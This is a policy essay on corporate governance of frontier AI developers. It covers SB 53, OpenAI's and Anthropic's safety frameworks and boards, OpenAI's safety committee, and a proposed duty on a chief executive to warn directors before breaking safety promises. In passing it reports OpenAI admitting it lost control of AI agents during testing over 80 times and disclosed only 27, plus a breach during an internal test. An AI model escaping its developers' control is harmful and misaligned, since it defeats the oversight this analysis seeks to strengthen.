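In February Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Competition explains the change better than fear of legal liability under SB 53, though that fear could have played a part, since the law had taken effect the month before. The new condition is about competitors,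 and Anthropic had already published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, so the pledge wasn't in the document that California could most easily enforce.

OpenAI's change looks much more like a response to the law. The company designed the Frontier Governance Framework to meet "baseline legal requirements", and said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go further. Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version of the older one. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would stop developing a model that reached a critical level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI research. It would also work with outside testers and apply the policy to models it used only internally. The Frontier Governance Framework has no commitment to stop, makes outside testing optional and mostly covers models that OpenAI has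 released.

OpenAI published the narrower framework three months after the Midas Project accused it of breaking the law by departing from the Preparedness Framework. The dispute may have prompted the new document, but the timing doesn't prove it. OpenAI also needed a public summary for the European code, and the new document covers loss of control, which the older framework reportedly doesn't. OpenAI has kept the Preparedness Framework in force, but some of its firmest promises are now outside the document it wrote for SB 53, and breaking them may carry no penalty under that law.

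These cases give the objection moderate support. Legal enforcement probably encouraged OpenAI to separate its legal obligations from its voluntary promises, and a personal duty on the chief executive would strengthen that incentive. But a voluntary promise still carries some legal risk. California alleges that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading partly because the company didn't follow its own internal policies. If a court agrees, a developer could be liable for breaking a voluntary promise it had advertised. The state is asking for only $2,500 per violation from each defendant, but it also wants a court order and any profits from the alleged misconduct.

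#### Legal minimums and a duty to report weaker promises

A legislature could stop Larkfield's lawyers from changing "will" to "may" by setting a minimum standard for safety commitments. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces as it implements the law. The state could require every large developer to list the outside tests for each new model and finish them before release.

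Setting such minimums means writing specific rules, which give companies certainty and are easier to enforce but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) explains these trade-offs and recommends starting mostly with broad principles under close supervision, then making the rules more specific over time. This advice assumes that regulators know less than developers and that good safety practices are still emerging. A rule about procedure, such as requiring companies to finish the tests they announced, would probably last longer than a rule about content, such as which cyberattack tests to run, because today's tests will become obsolete.

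Another solution is to make the chief executive warn the board by letter before the company weakens a commitment. Anthropic's chief executive would have had to send that letter before the new policy took effect on 24 February, then tell a regulator once the board approved the change. The directors presumably already knew about such a large revision, so the regulator would have learned more than they did.

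In May, OpenAI published a second framework with weaker terms instead of amending its older one. A company could do the same to avoid a duty to report weakened promises, so the duty would have to cover new documents on the same subject, and each old promise would have to count until the company openly withdrew it. OpenAI already presents material updates of the newer framework to its Safety and Security Committee, but it has up to 30 days after an update to tell the public.

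A company might respond to the duty by promising less from the start, so that it never has to report a retreat. Only a legal minimum would fully solve this problem. But the duty would still let a company change its mind, and sending one letter is a small burden when a promise has turned out to be unworkable.

### Conditions attached to money

The academy rule also covers the terms of a school's funding. This would be hard to copy for AI developers because their funders want very different things.

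A charitable purpose is often too broad to test a particular plan against. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* explains that California law requires a nonprofit to devote its resources to the public interest, and that the Attorney General supervises how it uses them. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 organisations accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission for profit, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). OpenAI maintains that its mission is still to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and both sides could cite the same product launch as evidence.

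Elon Musk made a similar accusation as a donor in *Musk v. Altman*. He had given OpenAI tens of millions of dollars in its early years, and the case came to trial in spring 2026, about a decade after the company's founding. A claim like his concerns an organisation's direction over many years, so it is of very little help to a chief executive deciding whether next week's release conflicts with what a donor intended.

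Grants can be just as open-ended. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a funder with a strong interest in AI safety, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its executive director joined OpenAI's board. The money was for general support, which OpenAI could largely spend as it chose. The board seat let the funder ask about plans, but such a grant contains few conditions that a plan could break. By contrast, the condition on Larkfield's imaginary $50 million grant would be as definite as the safety framework it refers to.

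The attorneys general obtained more precise terms from OpenAI in 2025. Under the restructuring agreements, the nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a change in the company's mission. This is close to the proposed duty's second step, warning a regulator, although it concerns ownership and purpose rather than model releases. Another term is much harder to check. It requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The company has not publicly explained which decisions count as safety and security matters, and a chief executive can't know directors' motives in advance.

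#### When investors want a faster release

Investors' terms can be definite but have nothing to do with safety. In 2025 SoftBank announced that its planned investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI could shrink to $20 billion if the company did not restructure by the end of the year. A chief executive who wanted to keep the old structure for safety reasons would have risked losing half the money.

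Suppose Larkfield has promised an investor that it will put its new model on sale by 31 March in return for $2 billion. On 24 March the testers find a problem and ask for two more weeks. If the duty covers every breach of funder terms, the chief executive must formally warn the board about the plan to wait. If the directors decide to wait anyway, the chief executive must report them to the regulator. Releasing the model on time would require no warning, provided the original tests were finished.

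Directors should know that a delay could cost $2 billion, but a legal duty that treats the delay as the suspicious choice would defeat its own purpose. The duty should cover only funder terms that protect safety or a public purpose, leaving investors to enforce commercial deadlines themselves.

### Actual breach, likely breach or reasonable doubt

Even when a commitment is fixed, a legislature must decide how sure the chief executive has to be that a plan breaks it. The legislature could require a warning when the plan does break the commitment, when it probably does, or when there is reasonable doubt about whether it does.

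Two variations on the early release of 16 March show where these wordings differ. In one, Larkfield plans to release on 29 March, after testing is due to end, but the testers think there is a 40% chance they will need until 2 April. In the other, the testers complete every test on 26 March but have not written their final report when the model comes out on 29 March.

| Wording of the trigger | Release on 16 March with cyberattack tests not begun | 40% chance that tests finish after release | Tests finished but report unwritten |
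|---|---|---|---|
| The plan breaks a commitment | Warning, unless the chief executive reads the promise narrowly | No warning while the outcome is uncertain | Probably no warning |
| The plan probably breaks a commitment | Warning, unless the chief executive is confident of the narrow reading | No warning, because 40% is less than half | Probably no warning |
| There is reasonable doubt | Warning | Warning | Warning, and probably a false alarm |

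If Larkfield made ten releases, each with a 40% chance of late tests, and changed none of its plans, it would break its promise about four times. Under the "probably" wording, the directors would receive no early warning of any of these breaches. Under "reasonable doubt", they would receive ten warnings, about six of which would prove unnecessary. The board is better off with the extra warnings, because the directors could answer each one by voting to release only once the tests were finished, which would remove the doubt and leave nothing to report to the regulator.

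A reasonable-doubt standard also handles disputed wording better, because it depends on what a sensible person who knew the facts might think. OpenAI called its own rule ambiguous in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, which is good evidence that a reasonable person could have doubted the company's reading of it. Under this standard, the directors would have been entitled to a letter before the release.

The low threshold works only for fixed promises and for checkable procedures, such as documenting why a risk is acceptable. It would not work for a broad aim such as serving humanity's long-term benefit, because someone could reasonably doubt that almost any new model meets it. The chief executive would have to send a warning before almost every release, and directors would soon stop reading the warnings.

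Fewer warnings should reach the regulator than the board, but the chief executive should not decide which ones. A legislature could require notice to the regulator whenever the directors go ahead despite a warning, unless the head of safety confirms in writing that the plan keeps the promise. Larkfield's head of safety could confirm this in a few minutes if only the final report was missing. On 12 March, with the cyberattack tests not yet begun, the head of safety would almost certainly refuse, and the regulator would get its notice that afternoon.

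## What a board needs in order to act on a warning

Larkfield's directors receive the chief executive's letter on Thursday 11 March and meet the next day. They know the release would break a promise and that nobody has started the cyberattack tests. But they don't know how long the tests would take or whether the company could release the model to a few customers first, and the people who could tell them work for the chief executive.

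OpenAI's directors have faced this problem under unusually detailed public rules. The attorneys general of California and Delaware required them in October 2025, before letting OpenAI turn its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation.

### The powers of OpenAI's safety committee

The California Attorney General's (2025) memorandum of understanding with OpenAI requires the company's directors to consider only its mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, when they decide on safety and security. If Larkfield had this rule, a director couldn't vote for the early release simply because a competitor's launch would cost the company sales. The director could still argue that humanity would benefit from having Larkfield's model first, so the rule may change directors' stated reasons more than their votes.

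The memorandum also requires the company to sign a contract giving the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The SSC can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when the model is within the risk thresholds that would normally permit it. The SSC could therefore act on a chief executive's warning without first deciding whether the plan broke a safety commitment.

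The committee's powers before a release are less clear. Its remit covers developing models as well as deploying them, but the memorandum doesn't expressly mention stopping a test or a training run. OpenAI has not published the contract or the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. The uncertainty matters because the Hugging Face breach happened during an internal test.

The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings. He also receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are sent about safety and security, so a warning letter to them would reach him too. That right wouldn't help him if the chief executive told the directors nothing. A duty to warn the board would therefore make it much more useful.

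### What the attorneys general would hear

Under the memorandum, the nonprofit must give California's Attorney General at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four events. The table lists these events and two other decisions. The information on Delaware's 21-day terms comes from Not For Private Gain's comparison of the two agreements.

| Decision | Notice to California | Notice to Delaware |
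|---|---|---|
| Change of control of the company | 21 days | 21 days |
| Change to the company's mission | 21 days | 21 days |
| Charter amendment that removes the nonprofit's sole right to appoint company directors or otherwise weakens its special shares | 21 days | 21 days |
| Moving the headquarters of the nonprofit or the company out of California | 21 days | None |
| Material change to the SSC's authority | Advance notice, with no fixed period | Probably, as a change in governance |
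| Breaking a safety commitment | None | None |

Delaware's other conditions are very similar. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the mission-only rule, the committee's power to halt releases and advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". Cutting a model's testing short wouldn't count as a change in governance.

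So if the committee and the company's directors all agreed to release a model before its promised tests, these terms would not entitle either attorney general to advance notice. California has a right to meet with senior company staff at least quarterly and with the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. An override might come up at one of these meetings, perhaps three months late, but the memorandum doesn't require anyone from the SSC to attend.

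The 21-day notice would still be a good model for telling a regulator about an override. A notice that omits material facts does not count as filed, so OpenAI can't start the 21 days with a vague letter. The Attorney General can also hire experts to review the event and charge the nonprofit for them. At Larkfield, a complete notice on 12 March would have postponed the release until 2 April, a week after the end of testing, so the chief executive would have had no reason to cut the tests short.

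The attorneys general could also, in principle, intervene after the fact if the SSC let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). But they would have to find out why the committee voted as it did, and the memorandum doesn't require the committee to write down its reasons. California sued both the nonprofit and the company in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), but neither of its claims was for breach of the memorandum.

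### The committee's first year under the agreement

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. He said that, besides the two formal requests for a delay, the committee had often asked for information or more data before a final review, and that this had also delayed models. The committee therefore probably does not approve launches automatically. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. It is also unknown what would happen if the committee refused a launch that Altman was determined to make.

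#### Who sits on both boards

Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the company. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, became the second on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline in the memorandum. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano also joined the SSC and observes the company's board without a vote.

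On the day he joined, Christiano wrote publicly that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The scorecard suggests that OpenAI appointed him for publicity after the Hugging Face breach, which may be partly true, but he seems a risky choice for that purpose. He will probably object in meetings too, but he and Kolter have only two of the full board's eleven votes.

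Some of the other directors have business reasons to want new models soon. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website, according to Not For Private Gain. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that is an OpenAI "Frontier Partner". Under the memorandum, most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. A warning could therefore go to people whose businesses would benefit from an early release, although none of this shows that these directors have voted badly.

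The nonprofit has a financial interest too. It will receive more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could lead the SSC to favour speed. This is a weaker concern than the customer relationships, because the extra shares would go to a charity, not the directors.

#### Staff and information

Not For Private Gain also complained in September that no public evidence showed that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit had hired people to make grants, but it had no chief executive, and the members of the SSC are part-time. At the trial, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. He replied that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

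Taylor's answer is reasonable for research, because the company employs the people who understand its models. Under the memorandum, the company must also lend the nonprofit any staff it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides if the two disagree. But borrowed staff eventually return to the managers whose plans they have criticised, and most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board.

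The committee may also be missing information. According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If the committee had relied on the public disclosures, it would not have known about the rest. OpenAI may have told the committee about all of them, and California has not yet proved its case.

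OpenAI could answer many of these questions in the public report on its mission that the memorandum requires at least once a year. Not For Private Gain asked that the report cover the committee's staff, the delays the committee had ordered and what it knew about earlier incidents. The first year ended in late October 2026, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a report by early December.

The committee's position could also change when OpenAI goes public, which it now plans to do in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. The memorandum protects the nonprofit's control only while the nonprofit holds its special shares. Giving up those shares would probably require 21 days' notice. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed that the SSC's contract will remain in force after the sale.

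### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can change who sits on the board, but the prospectus doesn't describe any power to stop a release. If Amodei warned the board on a Thursday about a release planned for Tuesday, the trustees would have to replace directors by Monday to stop it. OpenAI's committee could block such a release itself. But Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, while most of OpenAI's nonprofit directors also run the business they oversee.

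Anthropic's rules on tied votes could be a bigger problem. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), the board had seven seats in October 2026, before the company sold shares to the public. The trust was entitled to fill four, but one of those was vacant, so the trust had chosen three directors and stockholders had chosen three, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. The chief executive could break a tie, so if the six had split evenly over a plan of Dario Amodei's, he could have approved it himself. This rule may have changed, because loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again before the sale.

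Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use their shared 50.1% block of stockholder votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so Amodei would need the support of at least three others to control it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust's agreement is not public, so outsiders can't check whether the trustees would see a warning letter.

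The trust's power over the board should make the board more independent of Anthropic's executives, but it also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. That status exempts the company from some requirements on independent directors. The Standard reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its executives, on the committee that nominates directors.

### When the chief executive controls the votes

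The shares Anthropic gave its founders borrow from arrangements at Mark Zuckerberg's and Elon Musk's companies, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Power is even more concentrated at those companies. Zuckerberg alone holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Musk has long held a majority at SpaceX, the parent of xAI.

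Suppose Larkfield's chief executive held 60% of the votes. The directors would still have the legal right to refuse the early release on 12 March. But the chief executive could replace them at the next annual meeting, or within days if Larkfield's charter allowed it. Because the directors would know this when they voted, a board in this position advises its chief executive much more than it supervises him.

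A warning would still help. Replacing directors just after they refused to break a safety promise would look bad, so a chief executive might prefer to wait ten days. The directors could also resign. If a director of a listed company resigns over a disagreement about its operations or policies, the company must announce it within four business days, so the public would soon learn that something was wrong. If the case later went to court, the warning letter would be evidence that the chief executive had known about the conflict.

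Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is different because its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, does not control it. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, sit on the board and together held slightly more than half of the votes in 2025. A warning from Pichai would reach the two people who could certainly remove him, but it would do little good if they wanted the release themselves.

At companies like Meta, most of the benefit would therefore come from notifying the regulator. A legislature could require a chief executive who controls the votes to write to the directors and the regulator on the same day, since waiting for the board's decision adds little protection. The regulator would hear about some plans that the chief executive later dropped, but only from the few developers whose chief executives have this kind of control.

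### The governing body at Leeds Trinity University

Boards can also fail when nobody doubts their authority. Leeds Trinity University, in England, let other organisations teach courses on its behalf. Enrolment on these courses rose from 3,600 in 2020–21 to 9,400 about two years later, according to Times Higher Education's *Leeds Trinity first university fined over franchising failures* (2025).

The Office for Students, the university regulator, concluded that Leeds Trinity University lacked clear routes for escalating risks to its governors, which prevented them from effectively overseeing a significant part of its business, according to *Another reminder of the importance of university governance* (Jacoby-Danesh and Gallagher, 2025). The investigation covered October 2022 to February 2024, according to the regulator's *Regulatory case report for Leeds Trinity University*. The university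 accepted that it had breached its conditions on management and governance, and agreed to pay £115,000.

These findings concern missing arrangements, not executives hiding things, so the case is more relevant to the Hugging Face breach, where one team's observations didn't reach the people who needed them, than to Larkfield, where the chief executive knew everything. A duty on the chief executive creates one route to the board, but Leeds Trinity needed several, including one for staff concerns.

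The limits on growth are worth copying. They probably mattered more than the penalty, which came to about £20 for each of the 5,800 extra students. The Office for Students' *Specific ongoing condition (Leeds Trinity University)* (2025) lets the university admit no more than 2,115 students a year through its partners until 2027–28. The university must also satisfy the regulator that its governance is robust enough before it takes on new partners or more students with existing ones. An AI regulator with a similar power could make a developer repair its reporting to the board before releasing its next model. That would matter even to a developer that could ignore a $1 million fine. But American AI developers, unlike universities, don't depend on registration with a regulator, so a legislature would have to create this power.

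### What Larkfield's board would need

#### Independent directors and a vote without the chief executive

At OpenAI, directors with ties to the business can outvote those without them. Larkfield should therefore send the warning to a small committee where most members neither work for the company nor do business with it. Someone other than the company's board, perhaps the regulator or a trust, should decide who counts as independent. At least one member should have Christiano's kind of expertise, because an independent committee of retired bankers might not understand why the missing cyberattack tests matter.

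Anthropic's tie-breaking rule shows why the chief executive also needs a substitute. A chief executive who has proposed the breach should present the plan, answer questions and leave before the vote, with no power to break a tie. The same should apply to the chief executive's relatives on the board. The lead independent director would run the meeting. At Anthropic, that would currently be Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, instead of Daniela Amodei.

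The committee would still need someone to advise it against the plan, as the accounting officer does at an English academy trust. The chief executive can't sincerely advise against their own proposal, so Larkfield's head of safety could do this instead, in separate written advice to the directors.

#### Staff and a lawyer who don't report to management

Critics of OpenAI's SSC have been unable to find any staff working for it. At Larkfield, two or three people hired by the board's committee would make a large difference. On Thursday afternoon, one of them could call the outside testers and ask how soon they could test the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If the testers needed four working days, the directors could have the results by the following Wednesday, and would no longer have to choose between releasing the model without them and waiting until 26 March.

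The directors also need their own lawyer, because Larkfield's general counsel works with the chief executive every day and may have approved the plan. At OpenAI, directors who sit on both boards receive yearly training on their separate duties from outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer. That may be adequate for training, but the compliance officer shouldn't be the directors' main adviser when they decide whether to overrule the company.

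#### A deadline, written reasons and a record

The California memorandum does not set a deadline for the SSC to answer a warning or require it to explain its decision. Larkfield's rule could give the committee three working days and put the plan on hold until it answers. If the committee misses the deadline, the plan should count as rejected. Otherwise a friendly committee could let the release go ahead by doing nothing, without any director voting for it.

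If the committee votes to proceed, it should write down why, and its reasons should respond to the warning. For example, it would be enough to write, "We accept the risk of releasing without cyberattack tests because the model will go to 40 customers we know," which a regulator could check. A general statement such as "We considered all relevant factors" would not respond to the warning.

The committee's own staff should keep a file of the warning, the advice, the votes and the reasons. Kolter revealed the SSC's two formal requests for a delay in trial testimony, and a regulator shouldn't have to wait for a lawsuit to learn what a committee decided. The file should also include incidents that nobody thought serious enough for a warning, because a director who saw five in a month might ask a question that no single report would prompt.

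#### Protection for the person who warns

The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard it can be to tell discipline from retaliation. For a year after its head of safety gives a warning, Larkfield should need the committee's approval to remove them, and should have to prove that the warning was not the reason.

A chief executive may need protection too. If a board wants an early release and its chief executive objects in writing, the directors could dismiss the chief executive and hire someone who supports the release. The same one-year rule could apply, but only to a chief executive who advised against the plan.

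Directors who refuse a plan also risk being removed. At OpenAI, stockholders can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, as Not For Private Gain explains. The nonprofit received about 26% of the common shares in the restructuring. If it voted all of them against a removal, and every share had one vote, the removal would need about 90% of the remaining votes. That is strong protection, but it depends on the nonprofit supporting the directors who refused.

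### The cost in delay and candour

Under these rules, Larkfield's committee would have until Tuesday 16 March to answer the warning of 11 March. If it approved the plan that day, and the regulator then had five working days, the company could release the model on Tuesday 23 March. Breaking its promise would gain the company three days instead of ten, and many chief executives would decide that three days weren't worth a file full of objections.

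Delay is good when the breach is a bad idea, but it also hurts the company commercially. OpenAI said its September 2026 pause in training and evaluation had "a real competitive cost", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Anthropic has warned investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, NDTV Profit reports. If only one developer had to wait, its competitors would benefit, so the waiting period should apply to all developers.

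Waiting can also make people less safe. Suppose attackers are already misusing Larkfield's current model, and the company has a replacement that blocks them. Larkfield's framework promises twenty business days of outside testing, so releasing the replacement immediately would break that promise. The chief executive should be able to release it at once and write to the committee and the regulator the same day. This exception should apply only when the release reduces a danger that already exists, so a competitor's launch would not justify using it.

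The effect on candour is harder to fix. Directors who know a regulator may read their reasons will be more careful about what they say. One might not ask a basic question about cyberattacks for fear of looking ignorant on the record, and another might keep quiet about a doubt that could later help someone sue the company. The record should therefore contain the decision, the votes and the reasons, but not a transcript. Discussions with the committee's own lawyer should stay confidential.

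Even then, lawyers will draft some of the reasons, and after a few years they may all sound alike. The regulator could call the lead independent director and ask what the committee discussed. A director who had signed the lawyers' draft without reading the warning and arguing about it would probably struggle to answer.
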